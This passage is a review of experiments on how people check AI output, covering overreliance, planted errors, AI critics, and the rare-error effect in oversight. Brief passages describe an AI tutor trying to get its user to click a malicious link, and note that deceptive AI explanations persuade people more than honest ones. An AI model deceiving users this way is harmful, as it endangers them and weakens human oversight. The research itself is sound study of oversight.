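*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, which makes experiments with different scales comparable.

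Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

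Part of the average shortfall may be an artefact. Every measured score includes some luck, and the better of two scores is more likely to have been lucky, so it sets a standard that is slightly too high. This cannot explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was far ahead.

The pattern also holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the earlier analysis. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of the work. The analysis excludes experiments with a simulated AI, so it leaves out much of the research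 on planted errors.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an exception. People reviewed court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit, checking one legal requirement at a time. The AI alone did better than unaided people on every requirement, but people with its help did better than the AI on most of them. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most, and they gained more from the right ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

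Jain and colleagues looked for sentences on which people could beat the AI. They accepted the AI's verdict if more than 62% of its runs agreed, and otherwise let people decide. People decided 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time, so people had little to add.

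This division of labour was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, about 30 more than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

The 280 sentences are also a demanding test of reliance, because the AI was wrong on about two in five of them and people had good reason to prefer their own judgment.

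### Errors that nobody planted

Jain and colleagues used the AI's own mistakes rather than planting errors. They compared the AI's verdicts with those of the trained fact-checkers and afterwards sorted the sentences by whether the AI had got them right. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) gave the usual reason for separating the two groups, which is that average accuracy can hide the harm done by wrong advice.

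The advantage of natural errors is that nobody has to guess what a realistic mistake looks like or how often one should appear.

The main drawback is that the AI made mistakes more often on sentences that people also found harder. People who never saw the AI's work were right on 71.3% of the sentences that it got right and 61.5% of those that it got wrong. (This 71.3% is the average for individuals, and matches the majority-vote figure above by coincidence.) Advice did not cause this gap of about ten points, and researchers can avoid it by planting errors, as the study of radiology residents did.

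The sorting also depends on the trained fact-checkers being right. If most of them were wrong about a sentence, the experiment counted a correct AI verdict as an error. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but the sentences on which the AI gave different verdicts across runs may well be ones that experts also disagree about.

### Nine versions of one report

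In the main experiment, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated the doubtful sentences. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw different parts of the AI's report.

One group saw only the search queries and their results. Another also saw the evidence the AI had picked out, which was the quotations it judged most relevant, with links to their sources. Six groups saw combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score, from a verdict alone to everything together. The last group saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, as in a single-round debate.

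Everyone who saw the AI's work also saw warnings that it could be misleading, so any overreliance happened despite the warnings. It is unclear how much the warnings helped because there was no unwarned group.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
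| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did much better than unaided people when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score changed little. People who saw all three were right on 84% of the sentences that the AI got right, and they again did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. Showing a verdict and confidence score without reasoning also significantly reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong.

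Evidence without reasoning or a verdict was the only version that reliably raised people's overall score. It added eight points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the evidence scored 2.5 points higher than unaided people, a difference that chance could explain.

Each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so people who misjudged a sentence that the AI had also misjudged had generally given the same verdict as the AI. Unaided people matched the AI's wrong verdict by coincidence on 38.5% of its errors, compared with 36% for people given evidence and about 55% for people given the full argument. Signal-detection sensitivity was about 0.85 for unaided people, 0.95 with the reasoning and verdict, and 1.18 with evidence. The full argument mainly made people agree with the AI more, whereas the evidence improved their judgment.

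Other kinds of help may still be better than evidence for some sets of sentences. People scored about seven points higher with the full argument than with evidence alone when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way elsewhere, the full argument would give the higher average wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences, the AI alone did better than people with any kind of help.

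Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, did not significantly harm people's performance when the AI was wrong. This is only weak evidence that these versions are safe, because the estimates all pointed towards harm, by roughly four to eight points, and at least one narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. With a group of 72 people, an effect of that size could easily go undetected.

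### Help that people may have ignored

People who saw the two opposed reports scored 64.9% overall, and people who saw only search results scored 68.7%. Neither score differed reliably from the 67.3% that unaided people scored, and the same was true when claims the AI judged correctly and claims it judged incorrectly were considered separately. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored this help.

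The test of opposed reports was fairly weak. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version. They could also search the web themselves, whereas judges in most debate experiments depend on the advisers for the facts.

People spent longer on each sentence with any form of help than without it, and longest with search results alone. The AI's research seems to have been useful because it picked out quotations, which saved people from looking through everything the search returned.

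### When a wrong verdict comes with sound evidence

Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, regardless of the quality of the earlier steps. But an AI can find the right page, quote the right passage and then misread it. In that case, people who saw only the evidence might have had accurate material for a sentence that the experiment counted as an AI error. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that sorting by the quality of each step would measure overreliance more accurately.

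The caveat matters most for the best result, the evidence group's 64.0%. When the AI was wrong, people in this group never saw its verdict and could be misled only by its choice of quotations. The result therefore shows that hiding a wrong conclusion prevents it from doing harm. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can notice that an AI has picked misleading quotations or left out the decisive one. Human judges in consultancy, who had a single adviser, often went wrong by missing this.

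To test that, someone would have to sort the sentences by whether the quotations supported the correct answer, or plant misleading quotations on purpose.

### Bonuses and practice

Jain and colleagues also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. The bonus did not reliably raise overall accuracy, with or without AI help. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided people on those sentences, and the gap was, if anything, wider than without the bonus. Shaw and Nave's more effective payment came with immediate feedback on every answer, while this bonus depended on a person's accuracy over all their ratings.

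Practice changed the results more than money did. In later experiments, Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 doubtful ones. Evidence no longer reliably helped. People who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, significantly less than the 74.1% for people with no help.

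A plausible explanation is that practised people had learned to find for themselves what they had previously got from the evidence, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. They also had more correct answers that a wrong verdict could change. However, nobody assigned people to practise or not, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out or from differences between the waves unrelated to skill.

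The effect of practice also makes the study's highest score harder to interpret. Between the main experiment and the later wave, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with evidence, so that several people judged each sentence. The majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when unaided people judged the doubtful ones.

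But the unaided ratings in that comparison came from the start of the project, while the assisted ones came from a pool that included people who had taken part before. In the later wave, when both groups had practised, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence, so much of the two-point gain may have come from practice. The advantage of dividing the work was more consistent, since the combined system beat the AI's 87.7% in every wave.

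Most experiments could not have detected any of this, because each person takes part only once. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little opportunity to learn, for instance by never telling them whether they had been right. Studies with such feedback had somewhat better results. When people got feedback, giving them explanations was associated with the person and AI together doing better than the better of the two alone, but without feedback it was associated with their doing worse. These comparisons are across studies, so something other than feedback may be responsible.

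People who get feedback can learn when an AI tends to fail, which is different from learning to do the task without it. Practice in the DeepMind experiments clearly improved people's own fact-checking, but it did not seem to make them any better at recognising mistakes in a full report.

### The same approach on harder questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a study directed by Rishub Jain, later tested whether the approach works outside fact-checking. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included graduate-level science, long stories, puzzles, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

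The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority verdict of unaided people was right on 49.9%. Letting people decide some of the questions on which the AI was less confident raised the score to 69.3%, a gain so small that the study had almost no chance of confirming it. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify them. On the deception transcripts, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

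Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. The AI got 37.7% of these right and individuals working alone got 28.4%, whereas people had the advantage on DeepMind's 280 sentences.

In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller tasks, passed those it was unsure of to a person, answered the rest itself, and assembled the final answer. The table divides the 122 test questions by whether the AI's own answer was right.

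| Condition | Correct when the AI was right (46 questions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Delegated subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance. They report that people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

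However, this was not overreliance by the stricter test used at DeepMind, because people with help did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The 61% is also hard to interpret, because people who adopted the suggestion when the AI was wrong were still right 22% of the time. That would be impossible if they had all taken its wrong answer, so some presumably chose the other suggestion, which was sometimes correct.

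Signs of harm are clearer in the individual questions. On 15 of the 191 questions that Xu and colleagues examined, neither of the AI's two suggestions was correct, and most people who saw them answered wrongly, while most unaided people answered correctly. Eight of the 15 were factual searches, where a wrong suggestion may have kept people from searching for themselves. In other cases, people fixed on the AI's first suggestion and ignored a correct second one.

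Delegation produced no such difference between the AI's right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on the AI less when they work on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. But they describe an interface that did show people the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks. The AI also wrote the final answer, so these scores do not measure a person's judgment the way the other rows do. Delegation also did not reliably improve accuracy in either group of questions, so the lack of a difference is not much of a success.

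Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out the part that needs a human. In one transcript, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get its user to click a malicious link, and the evaluator had to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none covered the tutor's behaviour. Delegation failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test, including four on which the majority of unaided people had been right every time. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages marked.

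## Planted errors in the output of an AI grader or annotator

Jain and colleagues studied mistakes the AI made on its own. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) instead planted errors in an AI grader's scores.

EduPanel uses Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to watch teaching videos and score them from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing, with a written reason for each score. The scores depend on the intended student. For example, one video about cell division is meant for a seventh-grader who knows that living things are made of cells but has never heard the terms for the parts of a chromosome.

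### Twelve experts and 26 wrong scores

The 12 experts came from universities in Taiwan, and all had taught before. Each rated the same 12 videos on ten criteria, for 120 scores each. In the first round, they worked without the AI. In the second, they saw the AI's score and reason for each item, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could then revise their own score. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them. The experts did not know that the researchers had planted errors.

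Dong and colleagues replaced 34 of the AI's 120 scores with scores at least two points away, changing no more than three per video. They left eight of these out of the analysis, because the experts' ratings gave no clear answer or because spotting the error required knowledge missing from the video. Of the remaining 26 planted errors, nine were too high and 17 too low. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of a reference score.

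On average, the experts rated their agreement at 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. A randomly chosen rating of a planted error is lower than a randomly chosen rating of a correct score 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of responses to planted errors with an agreement of 1 or 2 | 44% (51% for scores that were too high, 40% for scores that were too low) |
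| False-alarm rate | Share of responses to correct scores with an agreement of 1 or 2 | 10% |
| Misdirection rate | Of the ratings that experts revised after seeing a planted error, the share that moved towards it and away from the reference score | 17% |

The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones fairly well, with a signal-detection sensitivity of about 1.1. But they left more than half of the planted errors unchallenged, even though each was at least two points off on a five-point scale. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

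Dong and colleagues suggest rechecking a score when experts disagree with it. This works less well when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 scores were wrong, experts with these rates would object to 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the right ones, so about four in five objections would be mistaken.

The planted errors also differed from the AI's own. The AI's own scores were too high by an average of 0.67 points on the criteria that depend on the picture and 0.24 on the others, while two-thirds of the planted scores were too low. Experts caught the low scores less often than the high ones, so they might catch a larger share of natural errors of the same size. But most natural errors were smaller than two points, and small errors are harder to notice.

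The paper also does not report whether the researchers rewrote the AI's reasons to match the planted scores. If they kept the originals, an expert might have seen a score of 2 beside a paragraph of praise, which would have made the error easier to catch.

### Noticing an error and changing a rating

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. The experts revised 21% of their ratings on the items with planted errors and 17% on the items where the AI was right.

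When the AI's rating was a planted error, it usually made sense for experts to keep their own. An expert who gave a video 4 for pacing and then saw the AI give it 2 could notice the error and keep her 4. The low revision rate is a weakness only where the AI was right and the expert was wrong. In the cell division video, for instance, the narrator puts DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the error.

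The 17% misdirection rate covers only revised ratings. The experts gave 312 responses to planted errors (26 errors times 12 people) and revised about 65 of them. Seventeen per cent of 65 is about 11, so a planted error moved a rating the wrong way in fewer than 4% of all responses. The paper presents the 17% alongside a "constructive-adoption rate" of 16%, the share of all ratings that moved usefully towards a correct AI score, but the comparable misdirection rate is about 4%.

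Even those 11 ratings may not be 11 separate decisions. Where the AI was right, experts revised about 163 ratings, and Dong and colleagues report that all of these revisions fell on 19% of the 80 items. That is about 15 items, or 180 ratings, so on average roughly nine in ten experts revised their rating on each of those items, while nobody revised on the other 65. Experts working independently would be unlikely to agree so closely. The paper lists a discussion among the experts as one source for the reference scores but doesn't give its date. A discussion before the second round ended would explain the pattern. If revisions on the planted errors clustered in the same way, the whole misdirection rate could come from a single planted score.

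The small effect on ratings also depends on the answer-first design, in which each expert's own score counted unless she changed it. When a grader only approves or corrects the AI's scores, the AI's score counts unless the grader changes it, so the catch rate matters much more. With a catch rate of 44%, up to 56% of these errors would have stayed in the final scores. The catch rate might well be lower among graders who had not first scored the videos themselves.

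Seeing the AI's scores seems to have helped the experts a little when the researchers hadn't altered them. On the 86 unaltered items, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, one researcher had set that reference after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, 0.05 to 0.10 points, with references based only on the experts' first ratings. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI.

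In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones, but this did not make them trust the AI less afterwards. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own view, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

### Why annotators accept wrong values

The teaching experts could reject a score without extra work. People who check an AI's labels for a dataset often have to do more to reject a label than to accept it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work makes them accept more wrong labels.

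The 2,784 participants, recruited online, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers presented the figures as extracted by an AI, but had prepared them by hand and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

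Beck and colleagues randomly assigned people to the eight possible combinations of three factors. They scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | With the requirement, people accepted more wrong figures and more right ones |
| Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong | No reliable effect |
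| Whether the most accurate 10% of people earned a £0.75 bonus | No reliable effect |

Of the three, only the requirement to enter the right figure made people accept more wrong suggestions, which the abstract presents as a cognitive shortcut. But people who had to enter a figure also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and they were right slightly more often overall (68% against 66%). After the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and time spent, accuracy was about the same with and without the requirement.

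Reluctance to do extra work would explain why people rejected fewer figures of both kinds. The requirement may also have made some people check more carefully, since anyone who doubted a correct figure had to look for a better one and would not find it. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group decide whether each figure is right and another group correct the figures that the first rejects.

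The researchers had expected the first three figures to leave a lasting impression, but three may be too few. Dratsch and colleagues used ten. People may also not have known that the first three figures were wrong, since Beck and colleagues describe no feedback on individual answers. The bonus may have failed because it was small and only a tenth of participants could win it.

The kind of error affected how often people caught it far more than anything the researchers varied. People caught 82% of garbled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Judging one correct figure, for the phone maker BlackBerry, required knowing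 two ways to calculate emissions from electricity, and only 21% of answers about it were right.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants filled in a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more figures, both right and wrong. Unlike in Shaw and Nave's experiments, the task could not have influenced people's survey answers, because the survey came first. But sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better at reading tables.

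A person who accepted every figure in the last seven tables would have scored 43%, and one who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. The participants did better than either, but no group worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes people would have made alone. Where the planted errors broke the rules, people might have made most of the same mistakes without the suggestions.

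*AI Knows Best?* (2025) did include such a group. Tutors and people recruited online judged examples of tutoring, some with an AI's label and some without. When the label was wrong, the tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, with no reliable difference between tutors and online participants. A bare label misled the online participants more than the tutors. The inexperienced readers of brain scans showed the same pattern.

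### Graders helped by an AI critic

A grader can simply accept or reject a score, but a critique can contain both sound and unsound complaints. In two early OpenAI studies of graders who worked with AI critiques, the researchers planted flaws in the work under review and did not alter the critiques.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list the faults in short summaries of articles and stories. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, each with a planted flaw that was hard to detect. Half of the people worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could copy any of them into their list with one click.

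People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. Saunders and colleagues recognised that people might be accepting whatever complaints the model produced, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every complaint. The writers considered 71% of the complaints made with the model's help valid, and 73% of those made without it.

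The share of invalid complaints therefore hardly changed, but their number went up. People made 0.96 valid complaints per summary with the model's help and 0.62 without it. Combined with the percentages, this implies about 0.39 invalid complaints per summary with help and 0.23 without. A developer training a model on these complaints would get more valid criticism but also more invalid criticism. These figures do not show how many of the model's invalid critiques people rejected.

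McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and wrote an explanation of each one. To ensure the bugs were hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find such bugs. It caught many more than the experienced contractors who reviewed the code by hand and spent about 50 minutes on a typical example.

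CriticGPT also flagged bugs that did not exist, and nobody had planted those errors. To study how people handled them, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained the critic's comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. Other contractors then rated the finished reviews without knowing who had written them.

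Contractors filtered out some of CriticGPT's false complaints, but not all. Reviews they wrote with CriticGPT contained invented bugs and trivial objections less often than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more often than reviews by contractors working alone. The paper shows these rates only in a plot, so there is no exact catch rate to compare with the 44% for teaching experts. Raters also agreed less about whether a review contained trivial objections than about whether it had caught a particular bug, so the comparison is somewhat noisy.

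The reviews that contractors wrote with the critic's help still contained some false complaints, but they were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone. Raters preferred the assisted reviews to unaided ones about 60% of the time, and preferred the critic's own reviews to unaided ones about 63% of the time. The contractors' editing made the critic's reviews more accurate, but raters were no more likely to prefer them to unaided reviews.

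McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for problems in ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported one, a person checked the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the person judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second reviewer gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Some of the gap must come from real problems that the first reviewer missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and it would also include any case in which a false complaint persuaded the person. No one knew the right ratings, so the real problems cannot be separated from any false complaints that people accepted.

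The researchers did know the right answer in a smaller experiment with programming contest problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the automatic tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and could not run the code. The critiques did not reliably help. McAleese and colleagues think the critic, an early version, was too weak to find bugs in solutions to problems this hard.

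Critiques can also mislead by drawing attention away from what matters. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a controlled experiment found that AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a survey respondent worried that reviewers would stop looking for other problems, assuming "the bot would have written it" if there were any. Developers in that study closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them, though many of those comments may have been trivial or irrelevant rather than false.

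### Critiques that are wrong on purpose

A direct test would show graders a mix of sound critiques and ones the researchers know to be false, then count how often the false ones changed a grade. Searches of recent preprints found no such experiment with human graders, though one may exist in medical or education journals.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments that planted something other than false critiques. The wrong scores in the teaching study appeared beside written reasons, but those reasons may have supported the original score. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people judged news headlines and trivia after an AI had called each one true or false, sometimes deceptively and sometimes with a reason. A deceptive explanation of why a true headline is false resembles a false critique. Deceptive explanations were more convincing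 than honest ones, but each concerned a single statement rather than a whole piece of work.

Other experiments put people in a different role or planted no errors. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers made an automatic grader give wrong marks on purpose and showed them to the students who had done the work. In a test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the four towards one view, which would matter if the critique were wrong. But four ratings of one paper cannot establish that effect, and nobody had planted an error in the critique.

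The method that McAleese and colleagues used for code would also work for critiques. Contractors could write plausible complaints about code that has no bugs, record why each complaint is false, and check that none is too easy to refute. Reviewers could then grade code with these false complaints, with real ones, or with none, so the experiment would also include correct advice and an unaided baseline.

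## How far the results carry beyond the experiment

In many of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good tool would be. Shaw and Nave's AI, for example, was wrong on half the puzzles. People who use AI in their jobs also work for longer than the participants did, have more to lose, and mostly face errors that nobody designed. Each of these differences could make the laboratory results too high or too low as estimates of overreliance at work.

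### How often the AI is wrong

Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time alone. She sees an AI's answer to each question, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it is right about 86% of the time when they disagree, so she should normally take its answer. If it is right 50% of the time, it is right only 25% of the time when they disagree, and she should ignore it. Always following the AI would raise her score to 95% in the first case and lower it to 50% in the second.

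In both cases, she would agree with the AI every time it is wrong. An experimenter who used the weaker AI would call her badly overreliant, although the same habit gains her 20 points with the stronger one. The ideal user described by Guo and colleagues would also follow the stronger AI every time if nothing in the questions revealed its errors.

This objection is fair only if people come to the experiment with habits that suit a better AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that they do. Its 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each participant picked the honest contestant in five transcripts, then saw GPT-4's picks and could switch to them. The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five,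 and told only half of the participants how many it had got right.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in score, hidden | Change in score, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The switching rates are shares of all answers, including those where the person and the AI already agreed. People who did not know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whether its advice was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right on about three transcripts in five, which was true only of the best version. Among people who knew the accuracy, those with the two weaker versions switched less, and the five-point loss disappeared. Researchers who hide a high error rate are therefore partly measuring how far people's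 expectations are from the AI's actual accuracy.

However, some overreliance remained after disclosure. An AI that picks correctly among three contestants 20% of the time does worse than a random guess, yet people who knew this still switched to its answer 14% of the time.

Comparing the rows of the table is risky because each level of AI accuracy was tested on a different set of five transcripts. Before they saw any advice, people were right on 28% of the transcripts for the weakest AI, compared with 41% and 37% for the other two. Comparing hidden with disclosed accuracy is safer because both groups read the same transcripts. But the disclosure gave the AI's accuracy on exactly those five transcripts, which no real user would know, and the best AI in the experiment was right only 60% of the time.

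A high error rate is sometimes realistic, because reviewers will see many mistakes in systems that send them only the cases where the AI is unsure. The AI was wrong on most of the questions that Xu and colleagues routed to people in this way. For these reviewers, an experiment with a 50% error rate is a better guide than one with a 5% error rate.

### Noticing rare errors

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may be more likely to miss each one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect in visual search, where people are more likely to overlook a target when targets are rare.

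Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at an American hospital missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. Half of the inserted scans showed cancer, compared with about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half of the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

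The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, be more motivated when they think they are reading a real patient's scan. The false-alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20% against 27%). Chance could explain that gap, but false alarms usually fall when targets are rare, because people become more reluctant to report a target.

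People without medical training also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in people who label data. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Combining more people's judgments did not help in that case, because a majority vote misses a target when most of the voters miss it.

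All of these people were looking for targets, such as cancers, which is a different task from noticing a flaw in a persuasive paragraph. But if people also miss AI errors more often when the errors are rare, they will overrely on good systems more than laboratory rates suggest. Suppose reviewers let through 40% of an AI's errors when half of its answers are wrong, and 70% when only 5% are. In 1,000 answers, they would miss 200 errors from the first AI and 35 from the second. They would miss a larger share of the better AI's errors, but the final work would contain far fewer errors.

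Some remedies may still work when targets are rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had people search for rare cancers with software that highlighted suspicious areas. People missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the highlights than when the highlights were there from the start. When people could choose whether to see the highlights, few chose to see them.

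### Long series of tasks

Participants may also follow the AI more as they tire. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues list earlier experiments that found overreliance, each with 20 to 50 tasks, and ask whether the long series of tasks caused it.

In their own experiment, the researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with a simple model's prediction shown above the text. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, and shuffled them. Some people did all ten blocks in one sitting. The others received links by WhatsApp and did one block at a time, at least an hour apart. Half of the participants also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction.

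In the single sitting, the share of people who agreed with the wrong prediction rose by about 13 percentage points over the series, from a little under half, while the time they spent per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about ten. Short sessions did not prevent this apparent fatigue. Agreement with wrong predictions also rose over the ten short sessions, except among people who saw no explanations, whose agreement fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's overall rates of agreement between one long session and ten short ones.

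The experiment does not establish the cause. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been tiring too. People may also come to trust a model that is usually right, however the tasks are spread out. And with 47 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from shorter sessions.

Better evidence against the objection comes from experiments that were too short to tire anyone. Shaw and Nave's participants had seven puzzles, the film experiments had six questions, and Bhattacharya's participants read five transcripts. Wrong advice lowered people's scores in all of them, so overreliance doesn't require a long series, though a long series may make it worse.

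A content moderator or a radiologist may judge hundreds of items in a day, while Zhang's participants took about 23 minutes on average. If their drift continued over a working day, a short experiment would understate the problem, but ten blocks are too few to show whether the curve would keep rising or level off. The order of right and wrong advice might also matter, though the first three suggestions made no lasting difference in Beck's experiment.

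### What people stand to lose

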